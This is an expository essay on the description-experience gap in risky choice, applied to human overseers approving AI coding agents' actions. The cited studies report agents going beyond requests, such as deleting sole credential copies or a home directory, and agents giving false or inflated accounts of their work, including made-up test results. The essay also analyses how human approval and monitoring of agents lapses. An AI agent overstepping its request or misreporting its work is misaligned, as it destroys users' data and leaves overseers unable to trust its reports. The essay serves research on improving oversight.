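Cubitt and colleagues point out that note-taking was optional for the students, so some may have forgotten part of what they saw. In their own experiment, the group with the whole deck, a full record and a clear assurance did not differ significantly from readers. Among other studies that made people sample everything, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, list one that found the usual gap, one that found no significant gap and one that found the reverse.

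Klingebiel and Zhu also question what counts as "the same information". Most experiments that try to equalise it match only the frequencies. If one person sees one success in five draws, for example, another reads "20%". The second person knows the probability, while the first has only some evidence that it is near 20% and may reasonably be less sure what to do.

They give the example of a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The launch is better on average if its chance of success is above 2/12, or 16.7%. A manager who knows that the chance is 20% can be certain that launching is better on average. Another manager has seen one success in five launches by other firms. If she starts out thinking that every success rate θ is equally likely, then after y successes in n launches the probability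 of each rate is proportional to

θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y)

With one success in five, there is a 26% chance that the true rate is below 16.7%, in which case she would do better to keep the old product. If she keeps it, a researcher would say she underweighted the rare success, although she had more reason to hesitate than the manager who knew the odds.

This helps explain her caution but doesn't make it the better choice. On the same assumptions, her best estimate of the success rate is two in seven, or about 29%, because five launches are too few to rule out higher or lower rates. So the launch is worth $3.4 million to her on average, more than the $2.4 million it is worth to the manager who knows the rate is 20%. Greater uncertainty can explain why samplers' choices are more mixed, but whether it should change a particular choice depends on what they believed beforehand.

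Klingebiel and Zhu measured the effect in two experiments with 513 people in all. One group sampled the options, another saw the record of someone else's draws, and a third read the same proportions as exact probabilities. The first two groups had the same evidence, so any difference between them comes from doing the sampling. The difference between the second and third groups comes from having a sample instead of the exact odds, and it accounted for 33% of the total gap. The act of sampling accounted for the other two thirds, but that estimate is imprecise. The odds that a person chose as if underweighting the rare event were 1.36 times as high after sampling as after reading a record, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.95, so the act of sampling may have no effect. Klingebiel and Zhu left out cases where people drew fewer than five times or never saw both outcomes of the risky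 option, so the 33% is a share of the gap that remains without the most obvious effects of small samples.

Most of the gap in sampling experiments therefore seems to come from which outcomes people happened to see, and some of it from how sure they could be. Format and memory probably add a little more, though nobody has established how much. These factors don't fully explain the feedback experiments. The best explanation so far is that people rely on a few remembered cases.

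### The hot-stove effect

Experience can also make people too cautious. One bad outcome leads them to avoid an option, and they then learn nothing more about it. Fujikawa introduces this problem in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* with Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) proposed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that some of what looks like a natural aversion to risk in people and organisations may come from learning this way.

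Suppose one button always pays 1, and another pays 5 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1. The risky button is better because it pays 2.5 on average. A person starts with it and keeps pressing as long as its average so far is above 1. If the loss comes on any of the first six presses, the average drops below 1 and the person moves to the safe button for good. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. People who switch no longer see what the risky button pays, so they never find out that they were unlucky.

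The opposite mistake corrects itself, because people whose first presses go well overrate the risky button but keep pressing it, and in time they see the losses too. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people tend to underestimate an option if they try it less often once they think it is worse, even if they never avoid it completely.

The hot-stove effect can therefore strengthen or counteract the usual gap. If the rare event is a prize, people tend to give up on the option before the prize appears, which looks like underweighting. If it is a loss, people who experience it early behave as if it were far more common than it is. Klingebiel and Zhu mention that people may also be cautious because they remember rare, extreme events out of proportion to how often they occurred. Full feedback prevents the hot-stove effect, since people can see what the option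 they avoided would have paid.

Overseers of AI agents rarely see what would have happened if they had allowed an action they refused. A user who loses one important document and then refuses every deletion may therefore stay too cautious, while a user who has been lucky so far will keep approving them.

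## What people do when they have both a description and experience

Experiments on the description-experience gap separate the two ways of learning, but in daily life people often have both. For example, a user who once lost a document to a careless deletion still reads the next prompt. In most studies that combine the two, experience has more influence, even when people can see a complete and accurate description. A warning can still make people more careful, but it works less well on people who have already taken the risk many times without harm.

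### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four states that a person facing a risk may be in: having only a description of it, only experience of it, both, or neither. Their main example is the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, after which between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 children have a seizure brought on by fever. They call their predictions for the four states an "exercise in extrapolation" because the predictions rest largely on experiments with gambles.

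First-time parents usually have only a description, so they would tend to overweight the risk of seizures. If they have read only about the vaccine's harms, they may lean against it. A table that also covers the disease should make the comparison fairer. When unvaccinated women come into contact with rubella at a certain stage of pregnancy, the virus harms 320 to 1,800 of every 10,000 unborn children, compared with 3 to 54 if the women are vaccinated. Parents who read both sets of figures would presumably overweight both risks, so the vaccine's harms would no longer stand out.

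The evidence that people overweight rare events they have only read about is weaker than the textbooks suggest. Erev cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that 80% of people would rather lose 5 for certain than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, but no real money was at stake. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) used real money and probabilities of 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, and found little or no overweighting. The clearest sign of it was that 55% of people preferred a gamble that paid 101 with a 1% chance and 1 otherwise to a certain 2, which is not reliably different from an even split. The paper suggests that overweighting may grow as events become rarer.

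A doctor who ignores the statistics and relies on what she sees in her own patients is judging from experience alone. If two in 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure, she needs to vaccinate 3,466 children for a 50% chance of seeing one, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. Hertwig and Wulff expect her to underweight the risk, and this prediction has the most experimental support. A bad outcome can instead make people overcautious, which is called the hot-stove effect, but the caution may wear off. In a study Hertwig and Wulff cite, young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month they made more, though not as many as before the collision.

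When people have neither a description nor experience, they can only compare the new thing to something they know. The researchers in Wuhan who saw the first reports of Covid-19, for example, could only compare it to something like a cold or an earlier epidemic. Research on the description-experience gap gives no prediction for this case.

Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when people have both a description and experience, experience often influences them more, and they sometimes ignore the description altogether. For example, nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to move away. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. They may have other reasons to stay, such as homes and jobs, so experiments are more informative.

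### Descriptions that stay in view

In the main experiment by Erev and colleagues, 125 students worked through 30 problems and chose between the same two options 25 times in each. They could read a description of both options throughout, and in nearly all the problems it included the exact odds. In each problem, they saw no results for the first five choices, then saw the results of both options after every later choice. One choice, picked at random, counted for real money.

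The problems covered 14 well-known anomalies, most of them ways people depart from expected value. Ten come from research on descriptions. One of these is the certainty effect, an extra preference for sure gains. Before feedback, people took an 80% chance of winning 4 over a certain 3 in 42% of choices. When both probabilities were divided by four, they took the 20% chance of 4 over the 25% chance of 3 in 61% of choices. With feedback, the two figures were 60% and 62%, so the effect had almost disappeared.

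Feedback removed or reversed most of the anomalies that appear with descriptions alone, but a few remained. For instance, people still avoided a bet with equal chances of winning and losing 50.

In one problem involving a rare harm, students could lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which is also an average loss of 1. Before feedback, 51% chose the sure loss. Erev reports that after five rounds of feedback, 65% took the gamble. The students went from no clear preference to a clear preference for the gamble, although this change is often described as a reversal of preference.

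In five rounds, 77% of people would never see the loss of 20. Unlike samplers, though, these students could read the odds on the screen, so anyone who understood and believed the description could learn nothing new from the results.

In this experiment, students came to give rare events less weight because they saw the results of their choices, not because they repeated them. Over the five rounds without feedback, their choices in problems with rare outcomes moved slightly towards overweighting, then moved the other way once feedback began. Another 29 students, who got feedback from the start, began to give rare events less weight after their first choice.

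Feedback doesn't make people take every gamble that usually pays off. When people chose between 19 for certain and a gamble that paid 20 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 20, only 21% took the gamble in the final rounds. The gamble usually paid slightly more, but its average payoff was only 16. The rare loss therefore still influenced people's choices when ignoring it would have reduced their earnings on average.

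Erev and colleagues then tested 60 randomly generated problems on another 161 students. In the problems where one option had a higher expected value and the students knew the odds, they chose that option 64% of the time before feedback and 67% afterwards. The average improvement was small, but feedback tended to help when the better option also paid more in most rounds and to do harm when it did not (the correlation was 0.65). For example, students chose a gamble with an expected value of 27.6 over a certain 29 more often after feedback, which showed the gamble paying more in 80% of rounds.

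### Why feedback changes choices when the odds are known

Erev and colleagues explain these results with a model called BEAST, short for Best Estimate And Sampling Tools. It assumes that people judge an option by its expected value and by the average of a few outcomes that come to mind. Before feedback, people often imagine these outcomes in a biased way. For example, they may treat every outcome in the description as equally likely, so the loss of 20 comes to mind half the time instead of one time in twenty. After feedback, they increasingly recall rounds they have seen, and a few of those often include no loss.

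The probability that an outcome comes to mind in one of the biased ways is

P = β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

where t is the number of rounds with feedback, β reflects how biased the person is at first, and θ reflects how strongly the person responds to feedback. If β is 3 and θ is 0.5, the probability is 75% before any feedback, 60% after one round and 37.5% after sixteen. The description stays the same throughout, but it has less and less effect on what people think of.

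The researchers tested the model in competitions to predict choices that nobody had yet observed. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) had reported separate contests for choices from description, choices after sampling and repeated choices with feedback. The models that best predicted choices from description were very different from those that best predicted choices with feedback. In 2015 the organisers asked for one model that could predict choices both before and after feedback. They received 25 entries, and the best twelve were all variants of BEAST.

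*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a later competition and compares BEAST with older theories on choices made without feedback, where prospect theory should be at its strongest. BEAST predicted the next person's choices as well as observing about 15 other people would, while the better version of prospect theory did only as well as observing seven. Plonsky and colleagues therefore question the usual assumption that people in these experiments understand and believe the descriptions they read.

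Doubt or confusion would explain why students changed their minds after seeing results they should have learned nothing from. But a model can predict choices well without being right about their cause. Students may have believed the odds and still disliked seeing, round after round, that the other option had paid more. Either way, telling people the exact odds does not stop their experience from influencing them. Hertwig and Wulff add that descriptions have even less influence on people with experience when the task and therefore its description become too complex.

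### Learning how far to trust an automated aid

People also learn how reliable a tool is from both description and experience. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. In two experiments, people used an automated detection system to help them spot phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender to steal information. The researchers varied how reliable the system was, whether they told people its reliability, whether people received feedback, and how difficult the emails were.

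Feedback brought people's trust in the system closer to the level its reliability warranted, both in the trust they reported and on an objective measure. Telling people how reliable the system was affected only the trust they reported. So someone can read an accuracy figure and report more trust in a tool without relying on it any differently.

Feedback improved people's judgement in the phishing experiments, whereas in the gambles it often led them to neglect a rare loss. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues studied common events. If a system is wrong one time in ten, a person who checks 20 emails with feedback has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the chance is only 2%, and almost everyone will conclude that it never fails. The phishing experiments support giving people feedback about frequent errors, but they don't show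 that feedback would teach anyone about rare ones.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

The students in the BEAST experiments had the description from the beginning, but many warnings arrive only after people have been taking a risk for some time. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) examined whether this timing matters.

Each person chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half the people read a warning about this loss before they started. The other half read it after 50 choices, along with a note that the risk had been there all along. By the start of the second half, everyone had read the same warning and made 50 choices. The table shows how often they chose the risky button in the remaining 50.

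| What people saw in the first half | Warned before starting | Warned after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the chosen button | 44% | about 63% |
| Payoffs of both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| Payoffs of both buttons, with any $15 loss revealed only at the end | 46% | 71% |
| Payoffs of both buttons, without making any choices | 77% | no significant difference |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance (p < 0.10), but it appeared again, more clearly, in the next two experiments, which also ruled out some other explanations. When people could see the payoffs of both buttons, those with the early warning could not have missed the risky button's good results. Holding back the loss until the end meant the researchers did not have to exclude anyone who had already seen it.

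Someone who reasons correctly should reach the same conclusion whether the warning comes before or after the safe rounds. The 50 safe rounds were also very weak evidence against the warning, because even with a 1-in-1,000 risk of loss per press, there is a 95% chance of no loss in 50 presses.

Barron and colleagues identify two reasons why the early warning worked better. The first is that people tend to repeat their own choices, and those warned late were already used to pressing the risky button. This habit explained about 80% of the difference immediately after the late warning, but its share soon shrank. The second is that people warned late had a lasting preference for the risky button, whatever they had chosen in the last few rounds. This preference explained 70% to 90% of the difference over the whole second half.

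An early warning may help only if it comes when people are making decisions. In the experiment in the bottom row of the table, people only watched outcomes during the first 50 rounds, and the early warning gave no detectable advantage. People who had read it still chose the risky button 77% of the time. With 60 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Barron and colleagues also mention a trial of an interactive DVD on sexually transmitted diseases that asked adolescent girls what they would do in various scenes. The DVD reduced risky behaviour and infections more than a book with the same information.

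The people who got the late warning may not have chosen badly. Pressing the risky button 100 times earns about $11.49 on average, compared with $10 for the safe one, but carries a 9.5% chance of at least one $15 loss. In a fifth experiment, people read full descriptions of both buttons and chose one for all 100 rounds. Only 28% chose the risky button. Barron and colleagues take this as a sign that early warnings bring people closer to the level of risk they would choose with full information. Even people with an early warning chose the risky button about half the time, which also suggests that receiving the extra 3 cents repeatedly is more tempting than reading about it.

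The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. In 1995 the US drug regulator ordered a prominent warning on the stomach drug cisapride. Use among first-time patients fell by 17%, but use among repeat patients rose by 2%. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because repeat patients may have had more to gain from the drug or good reason to think they tolerated it.

### A warning after a long safe record

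A written warning can still influence someone who has taken a risk many times without harm. In the first of Barron's experiments, people chose the risky button 84% of the time before they read the warning and about 63% afterwards. The true effect was probably larger, because in the early rounds some of them were still learning that the risky button paid more. But even after the warning, they were less cautious than people who had known about the loss from the start.

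In that experiment, people learned from the warning about a loss they had never heard of. A warning about a familiar risk probably has less effect. The students in the study by Erev and colleagues saw the odds in every round, and their choices still shifted towards the gamble. Neither study tested whether repeating or rewording a warning would restore its effect. Fifty safe button presses are also a short record compared with years of taking a drug or living near a volcano.

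Whether it is a mistake to discount a warning depends on how long the safe record is compared with how rare the harm is. A person who has seen 5,000 safe outcomes has good reason to doubt a warning of a 1-in-1,000 risk, because a run that long would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the warning were right. With a 1-in-100,000 risk, the same run would have a 95% chance of occurring, so it gives the person hardly any reason to doubt the warning.

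## What the gap predicts for someone approving an agent's actions

The experiments on the description-experience gap used buttons, cards and small sums of money. Someone who wanted to apply them to the approval of agents' actions might argue as follows:

1. Approving an action is a choice under risk, because the action may turn out well or badly.
2. Serious harm is rare.
3. The overseer learns about the action from a description.
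4. People give too much weight to rare events that they read about.
5. Overseers therefore give too much weight to rare harms, and reject or double-check too many safe actions.

The conclusion is probably wrong for most permission prompts, mainly because the descriptions in the experiments included the possible loss and usually its probability, while most prompts include neither. Overseers also gain experience as they approve more actions, so predictions have to depend on what a particular overseer has read and seen.

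### Whether the premises hold

Approving an action is a choice under risk because the result is uncertain. But a laboratory gamble offers two options, and an overseer usually has a third, which is to investigate before answering. Huber (2017), in *Evaluation-Dependent Representation in Risk Defusing*, uses the term "risk-defusing operator" for an extra step that removes or reduces a risk, such as getting vaccinated before a trip or copying the shared folder before a deletion. When researchers use realistic scenarios instead of gambles, people who know that a bad outcome is possible often look for such a step instead of asking for exact probabilities. In one study, 83% of people looked for a way to avert or offset a bad outcome, while only 39% looked for a way to make a good one more likely. An overseer's typical mistake may therefore be to skip a check or to spend too long on one.

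Whether harm is rare depends on the agent and the job. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless tasks in which they could do damage by going beyond the request. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. Over about 7,500 runs in total, agents overstepped the request between 0.2% and 27.7% of the time, depending on the agent and the model behind it. The researchers designed the tasks as traps, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users suffer harm. But the highest rate is too high to call overstepping rare in these tests, so an overseer can't assume that every agent seldom oversteps.

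A bigger problem with the premise about descriptions is that a permission prompt describes an action and leaves the reader to work out what might go wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the conventional approval screen as one that omits the action's arguments, the relevant policy, the earlier steps and the consequences. But overweighting a harm seems to depend partly on seeing it named, which Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, call the mere-presentation effect. In an experiment they cite, people put the probability that a car wouldn't start because of a defective fuel system at 15% on average, and at 23% when they saw a list of possible fuel problems. Hertwig and Wulff expect warnings to work similarly, with people judging second-hand smoke to be more dangerous if the warning lists asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease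 than if it only says that smoke harms health. If a prompt doesn't mention that a contract could be lost, readers can overweight that risk only if they think of it themselves.

Even when people can read a harm and its odds, they may not overweight the harm by much, since Erev and colleagues found little or no overweighting when real money was at stake. And overseers don't rely on descriptions alone for long. Marchiori and Aharon (2015), in *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*, give the example of insurance against a natural disaster whose frequency is public knowledge. Research on one-off described choices suggests that people will buy it at a price equal to their expected loss, but research on repeated choices suggests that they won't, because they come to act as if "it won't happen to me". The simple version of the gap can't predict which of these applies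 to someone who has both a description and feedback, as an overseer does by the two-hundredth prompt. The experiments that combined the two suggest that experience will usually have more influence.

Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, make the same kind of extrapolation for police officers. Most police encounters end without violence, so they expect experienced officers to overreact to unlikely threats less than new officers do. They add that colleagues' stories, news coverage and training can make violence seem common, which could cancel out the effect of experience. Users of coding agents also hear stories, mostly about wiped drives, and these could have a similar effect.

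### Unseen outcomes

In a feedback experiment, people see a result every time they press a button. An overseer's approvals and rejections often have unseen outcomes.

The overseer often sees the agent's own account instead. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the file-damage reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by making up test results.

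Truthful accounts also leave out a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, so a report has to leave some out to be shorter than the log. But the median report made only four claims, and about a third of all claims were about outcomes.

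A report can also describe a real action but claim more than the action showed. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the real client program, and then assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. This user found out quickly because they needed the plugin, but someone who reads that an agent has removed only old files may have no reason to check.

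People who check an agent's work can still miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected agents' work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same.

An overseer who misses a harm will remember the approval as safe. If harm follows a fraction p of approvals and the overseer notices a fraction q of those harms, their estimate of the risk from experience will be p × q, which is too low. More experience will make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

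### The shared folder in numbers

The request to delete old files from the team's folder shows how much this can matter. The starting figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that one such deletion in 200 destroys something the team needs, and that replacing it takes 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. The user could list the files that the command would delete and look through them, which takes two minutes and always reveals the problem. Without the check, the expected loss is

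1/200 × 1,200 minutes = 6 minutes

The check takes two minutes and saves six on average, so it is worth doing. It would still be worth doing if it caught only 40% of the problems, or if only one deletion in 500 caused harm. At one in 600, it would take as much time as it saves.

If the prompt states the 1-in-200 risk, the weighting function from cumulative prospect theory turns 0.005 into about 0.025. A reader whose judgments fit it will act as if the risk were 1 in 40 and the expected loss 30 minutes. Under the full theory, which also discounts large losses, the reader would give up about 18 minutes to avoid the risk. Both figures are extrapolations, since the risk is below 1% and the loss is time instead of money.

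Overweighting does no harm in this example because the two-minute check is worth running anyway. It would cause a mistake only if the check took more than six minutes but less than the 18 or 30 that the reader is willing to spend.

Underweighting does more harm. A user who approves 200 such requests without checking, each with a 0.5% chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If users notice only a fifth of harms, the chance that they notice any is just 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

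Users who are lucky have what looks like good evidence that checking is a waste of time. Someone who gets through 200 requests without harm is six hours and 40 minutes ahead of a colleague who checked every time. But on average, 200 unchecked approvals destroy 20 hours of work, three times as long as the checks would have taken. Skipping the check saves time in 199 cases out of 200 but loses time on average. In the experiments by Erev and colleagues, feedback tended to make choices worse in this kind of problem.

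A clean record is some evidence that the agent is safe, so the user should be somewhat reassured. Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession to illustrate the confidence of people who live near Vesuvius. For someone who starts out thinking that every rate of harm is equally likely, the rule puts the chance of harm after n harmless approvals at

1 / (n + 2)

After 200 harmless approvals, the estimated chance of harm is 1 in 202, and the expected loss is still 5.9 minutes. The user would need about 600 harmless approvals before a two-minute check stopped being worthwhile, or about 3,000 if they notice only a fifth of harms. Someone with good reason to trust the agent from the start would need fewer. But research on small samples suggests that people rely on only a few past cases. A person who thinks back to ten approvals will find no harm among them at least 95% of the time, and may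 stop checking much sooner.

Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If only one deletion in 2,000 caused harm, 90% of users would see no harm in 200 requests. But the expected loss per deletion would be 36 seconds of work, and a two-minute check would save more time than it took only if the possible loss was more than about 67 hours. So users who stop checking a more reliable agent aren't necessarily being complacent.

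### Predictions for different overseers

The gap predicts that overseers will make different errors on the same request, depending on what they have read and experienced. In the table, "too cautious" and "too lax" are relative to the expected loss.

| Overseer | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who reads about an explicit risk | Too cautious | Offered a 15-minute check in the example above, most newcomers decline it |
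| Newcomer who sees a bare command | Judges whether the command fits the request and has no risk to weigh | Naming the harm doesn't change how often newcomers check |
| Practised approver who has noticed no harm | Too lax | Practised approvers check as often as newcomers who read the same request |
| Overseer who recently suffered a loss | Too cautious for a while | Checks and rejections don't increase after the loss, or never fall again |
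| Overseer who usually rejects | Doesn't learn whether the rejections were right, so stays too cautious | Showing what the rejected actions would have done makes no difference |

The prediction that newcomers will overweight a rare risk they read about is weak, because researchers often find little overweighting and some extra caution may be justified. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) points out that estimates of rare events are less certain, relative to their size, than estimates of common ones. If the stated 1-in-200 risk rests on a single accident in 200 deletions, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 2 in 202, which raises the expected loss from six minutes to nearly 12. In a fair test of the prediction, people would have to know how reliable the stated figure is.

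A newcomer who sees only the command will probably approve it if it looks like what they asked for. Huber found that more than 80% of people start with an option's advantages and look for drawbacks once it seems attractive. The deletion has an obvious advantage, because the folder is full, but the prompt doesn't mention a drawback. The newcomer may seem relaxed about risk, but could become too cautious as soon as someone adds a line about lost contracts.

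Other theories also predict that practised approvers will be too lax. Mitchell and colleagues list approval fatigue, automation bias (accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong) and complacency. A fall in vigilance during a long session, like the one Anthropic measured, fits fatigue at least as well as it fits learning from safe outcomes. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could give two groups the same number of prompts and let only one group see an approved action cause damage. That group should then check more than the other if experience of outcomes matters, and about the same amount if only the number of prompts does.

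Some evidence complicates the prediction. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a study by Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. They may have redirected their attention rather than lost it. In *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability*, people who could read the probability of an accident ignored both recent accidents and the number so far. If overseers reacted the same way, stating the risk in each prompt would keep a clean record from influencing them. But the students in the experiments by Erev and colleagues changed their choices even with the odds on the screen.

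**The overseer who recently suffered a loss.** Hertwig and Wulff call a cautious spell like that of the young drivers after a crash an "experiential refractory period", and expect it to last longer after more serious harm. In button-pressing experiments, however, the reaction to a rare loss fades within a few trials and then returns, a pattern called wavy recency. If overseers behaved this way, a user who lost a file on Monday morning might be approving freely again a few prompts later and become cautious in the afternoon. A lost contract is probably more like a crash than like a few lost points, but nobody seems to have tested which pattern applies to approval requests.

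The reaction may also depend on whom the user blames. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 138 students choose between a sure payment and a risky one that could turn out higher or lower. Some believed a lottery decided the result, and others believed a partner did. After a bad result, willingness to take the risk fell by 1.3 points on a nine-point scale when students blamed a partner, but it didn't fall when they blamed the lottery. Each group had only about 35 people, and the partners were simulated. A user who thinks of the agent as a colleague who made a bad decision may therefore stay cautious longer than one who thinks of it as software with a bug.

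Suppose a user rejects an agent's command to delete files from a folder every time, and spends an hour clearing out the folder by hand instead. The agent would have deleted the right files 199 times out of 200, but the user never finds this out. The user can therefore stay too cautious because of the hot-stove effect, in which people who avoid an option don't get the experience that would correct their low opinion of it.

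Experiments partly support this. In *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior*, people skipped questions that could bring a penalty more often when skipping gave them no feedback than when it did. But the group without feedback gave better answers overall, so feedback on avoided risks doesn't always improve decisions. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested whether people notice that an option is getting better or worse. When people saw results only for the option they chose, they later picked the better option 44% of the time if the changing option had improved and 67% if it had worsened. When they saw results for both options, the figures were 52% and 64%. The missing information seems to explain about half of the difference between improvement and worsening, so a user who has given up on an agent might be slow to return to an improved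 version even after seeing evidence that it now works.

### Judging intent instead of risk

The most serious objection is that a user approving a command is judging whether the agent is doing what they asked and staying within its limits, not taking a gamble. Similarly, a manager can refuse an employee's request to read a colleague's private mail without estimating the probability of harm.

There is good evidence that overseers think this way. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that practitioners decide on permissions by asking how far an action reaches, how risky it is and whether the task calls for it. They also consider how well they know the agent and what environment it runs in. The study recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user intended, and let users reject one action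 without rejecting the whole approach, two distinctions that have no equivalent in a gamble.

In 76 of the 290 accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it went too far with the right one. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as one that goes beyond what the request explicitly or implicitly authorises and that changes something or reads something sensitive. The definition does not involve probability. When they removed a passage stating the task's limits from the request, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped those limits rose from zero to 17.1%.

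The objection is right for actions that clearly break the user's limits, and weighing odds would be the wrong way to decide on them. But a user can approve of the intent and still get a disaster. In another of the reports, the agent's goal and intended scope were both fine. It tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because command shells use that symbol as shorthand for the home directory.

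Users may also be unsure what their request covers. The user who asked for a clean-up of old files may never have considered whether "old" includes the template that the team opens every week. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately about the risk of 125 agent actions, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A user who is unsure whether the command goes too far still has to decide whether finding out is worth two minutes, which depends on how likely a problem is and how much harm it would do.

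Past outcomes probably affect this judgement too. Practitioners considered their familiarity with the agent, among other things, and someone who has seen an agent stay within its limits 200 times will expect it to do so again. The objection therefore mainly weakens the prediction about newcomers who read an explicit risk, because only that prediction depends on how people weight stated odds. The predictions about practised approvers, people who recently suffered a loss and people who usually reject assume only that overseers judge the next action by the outcomes they happen to have seen.

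## What approval records and experiments show

Overseers become laxer with practice, as the gap predicts. But in the largest experiment so far, most people approved a dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much experience that could mislead them. Tiredness, habit and misplaced trust could also explain much of the later decline in caution.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

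Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Given the gap, we would expect this drop among practised approvers who have noticed no harm.

But the drop accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had been as alert as the early ones, 83% would still have approved the command. The early testers can't have learned much from safe outcomes so quickly, although professional testers may have brought habits with them. Their 83% approval rate fits better with the prediction for newcomers who see a bare command and judge only whether it looks like part of the job.

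The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one person in seven always catches such commands, or that everyone catches one in seven of them.

Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, people who click quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. Part of the drop would then come from differences between people rather than from individuals changing as they answered more prompts. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts with automated approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

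Even so, the study is more informative than the approval rate among ordinary users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users catch these as often as the testers did. In 10,000 prompts, users would refuse 300 commands, but only one or two of those would be dangerous. They would refuse the rest for other reasons, such as a wrong file name. The approval rate could therefore change a lot even if people caught dangerous commands just as well as before. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in an earlier article. Users may have become less careful since then, but the agent may have improved, or different people may now be answering the prompts.

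People also let harmful actions through in real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the rates don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. People who approve by hand may also do different work from those who use automated approval.

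### When bad requests are common

People did much better in a study where the requests they should refuse were common and written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

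The 34 people who judged every action themselves blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time, but still approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. They were clearly reading the prompts. Most (88%) allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling.

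The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Yan's participants read sentences instead of code, looked for overreach instead of danger, and had just answered questions about similar actions. But the comparison shows that people can refuse a good share of unwanted actions without blocking much useful work.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They may reject plans mainly because they want Claude to do something else. Exaggerated fear of described risks can't easily explain the difference.

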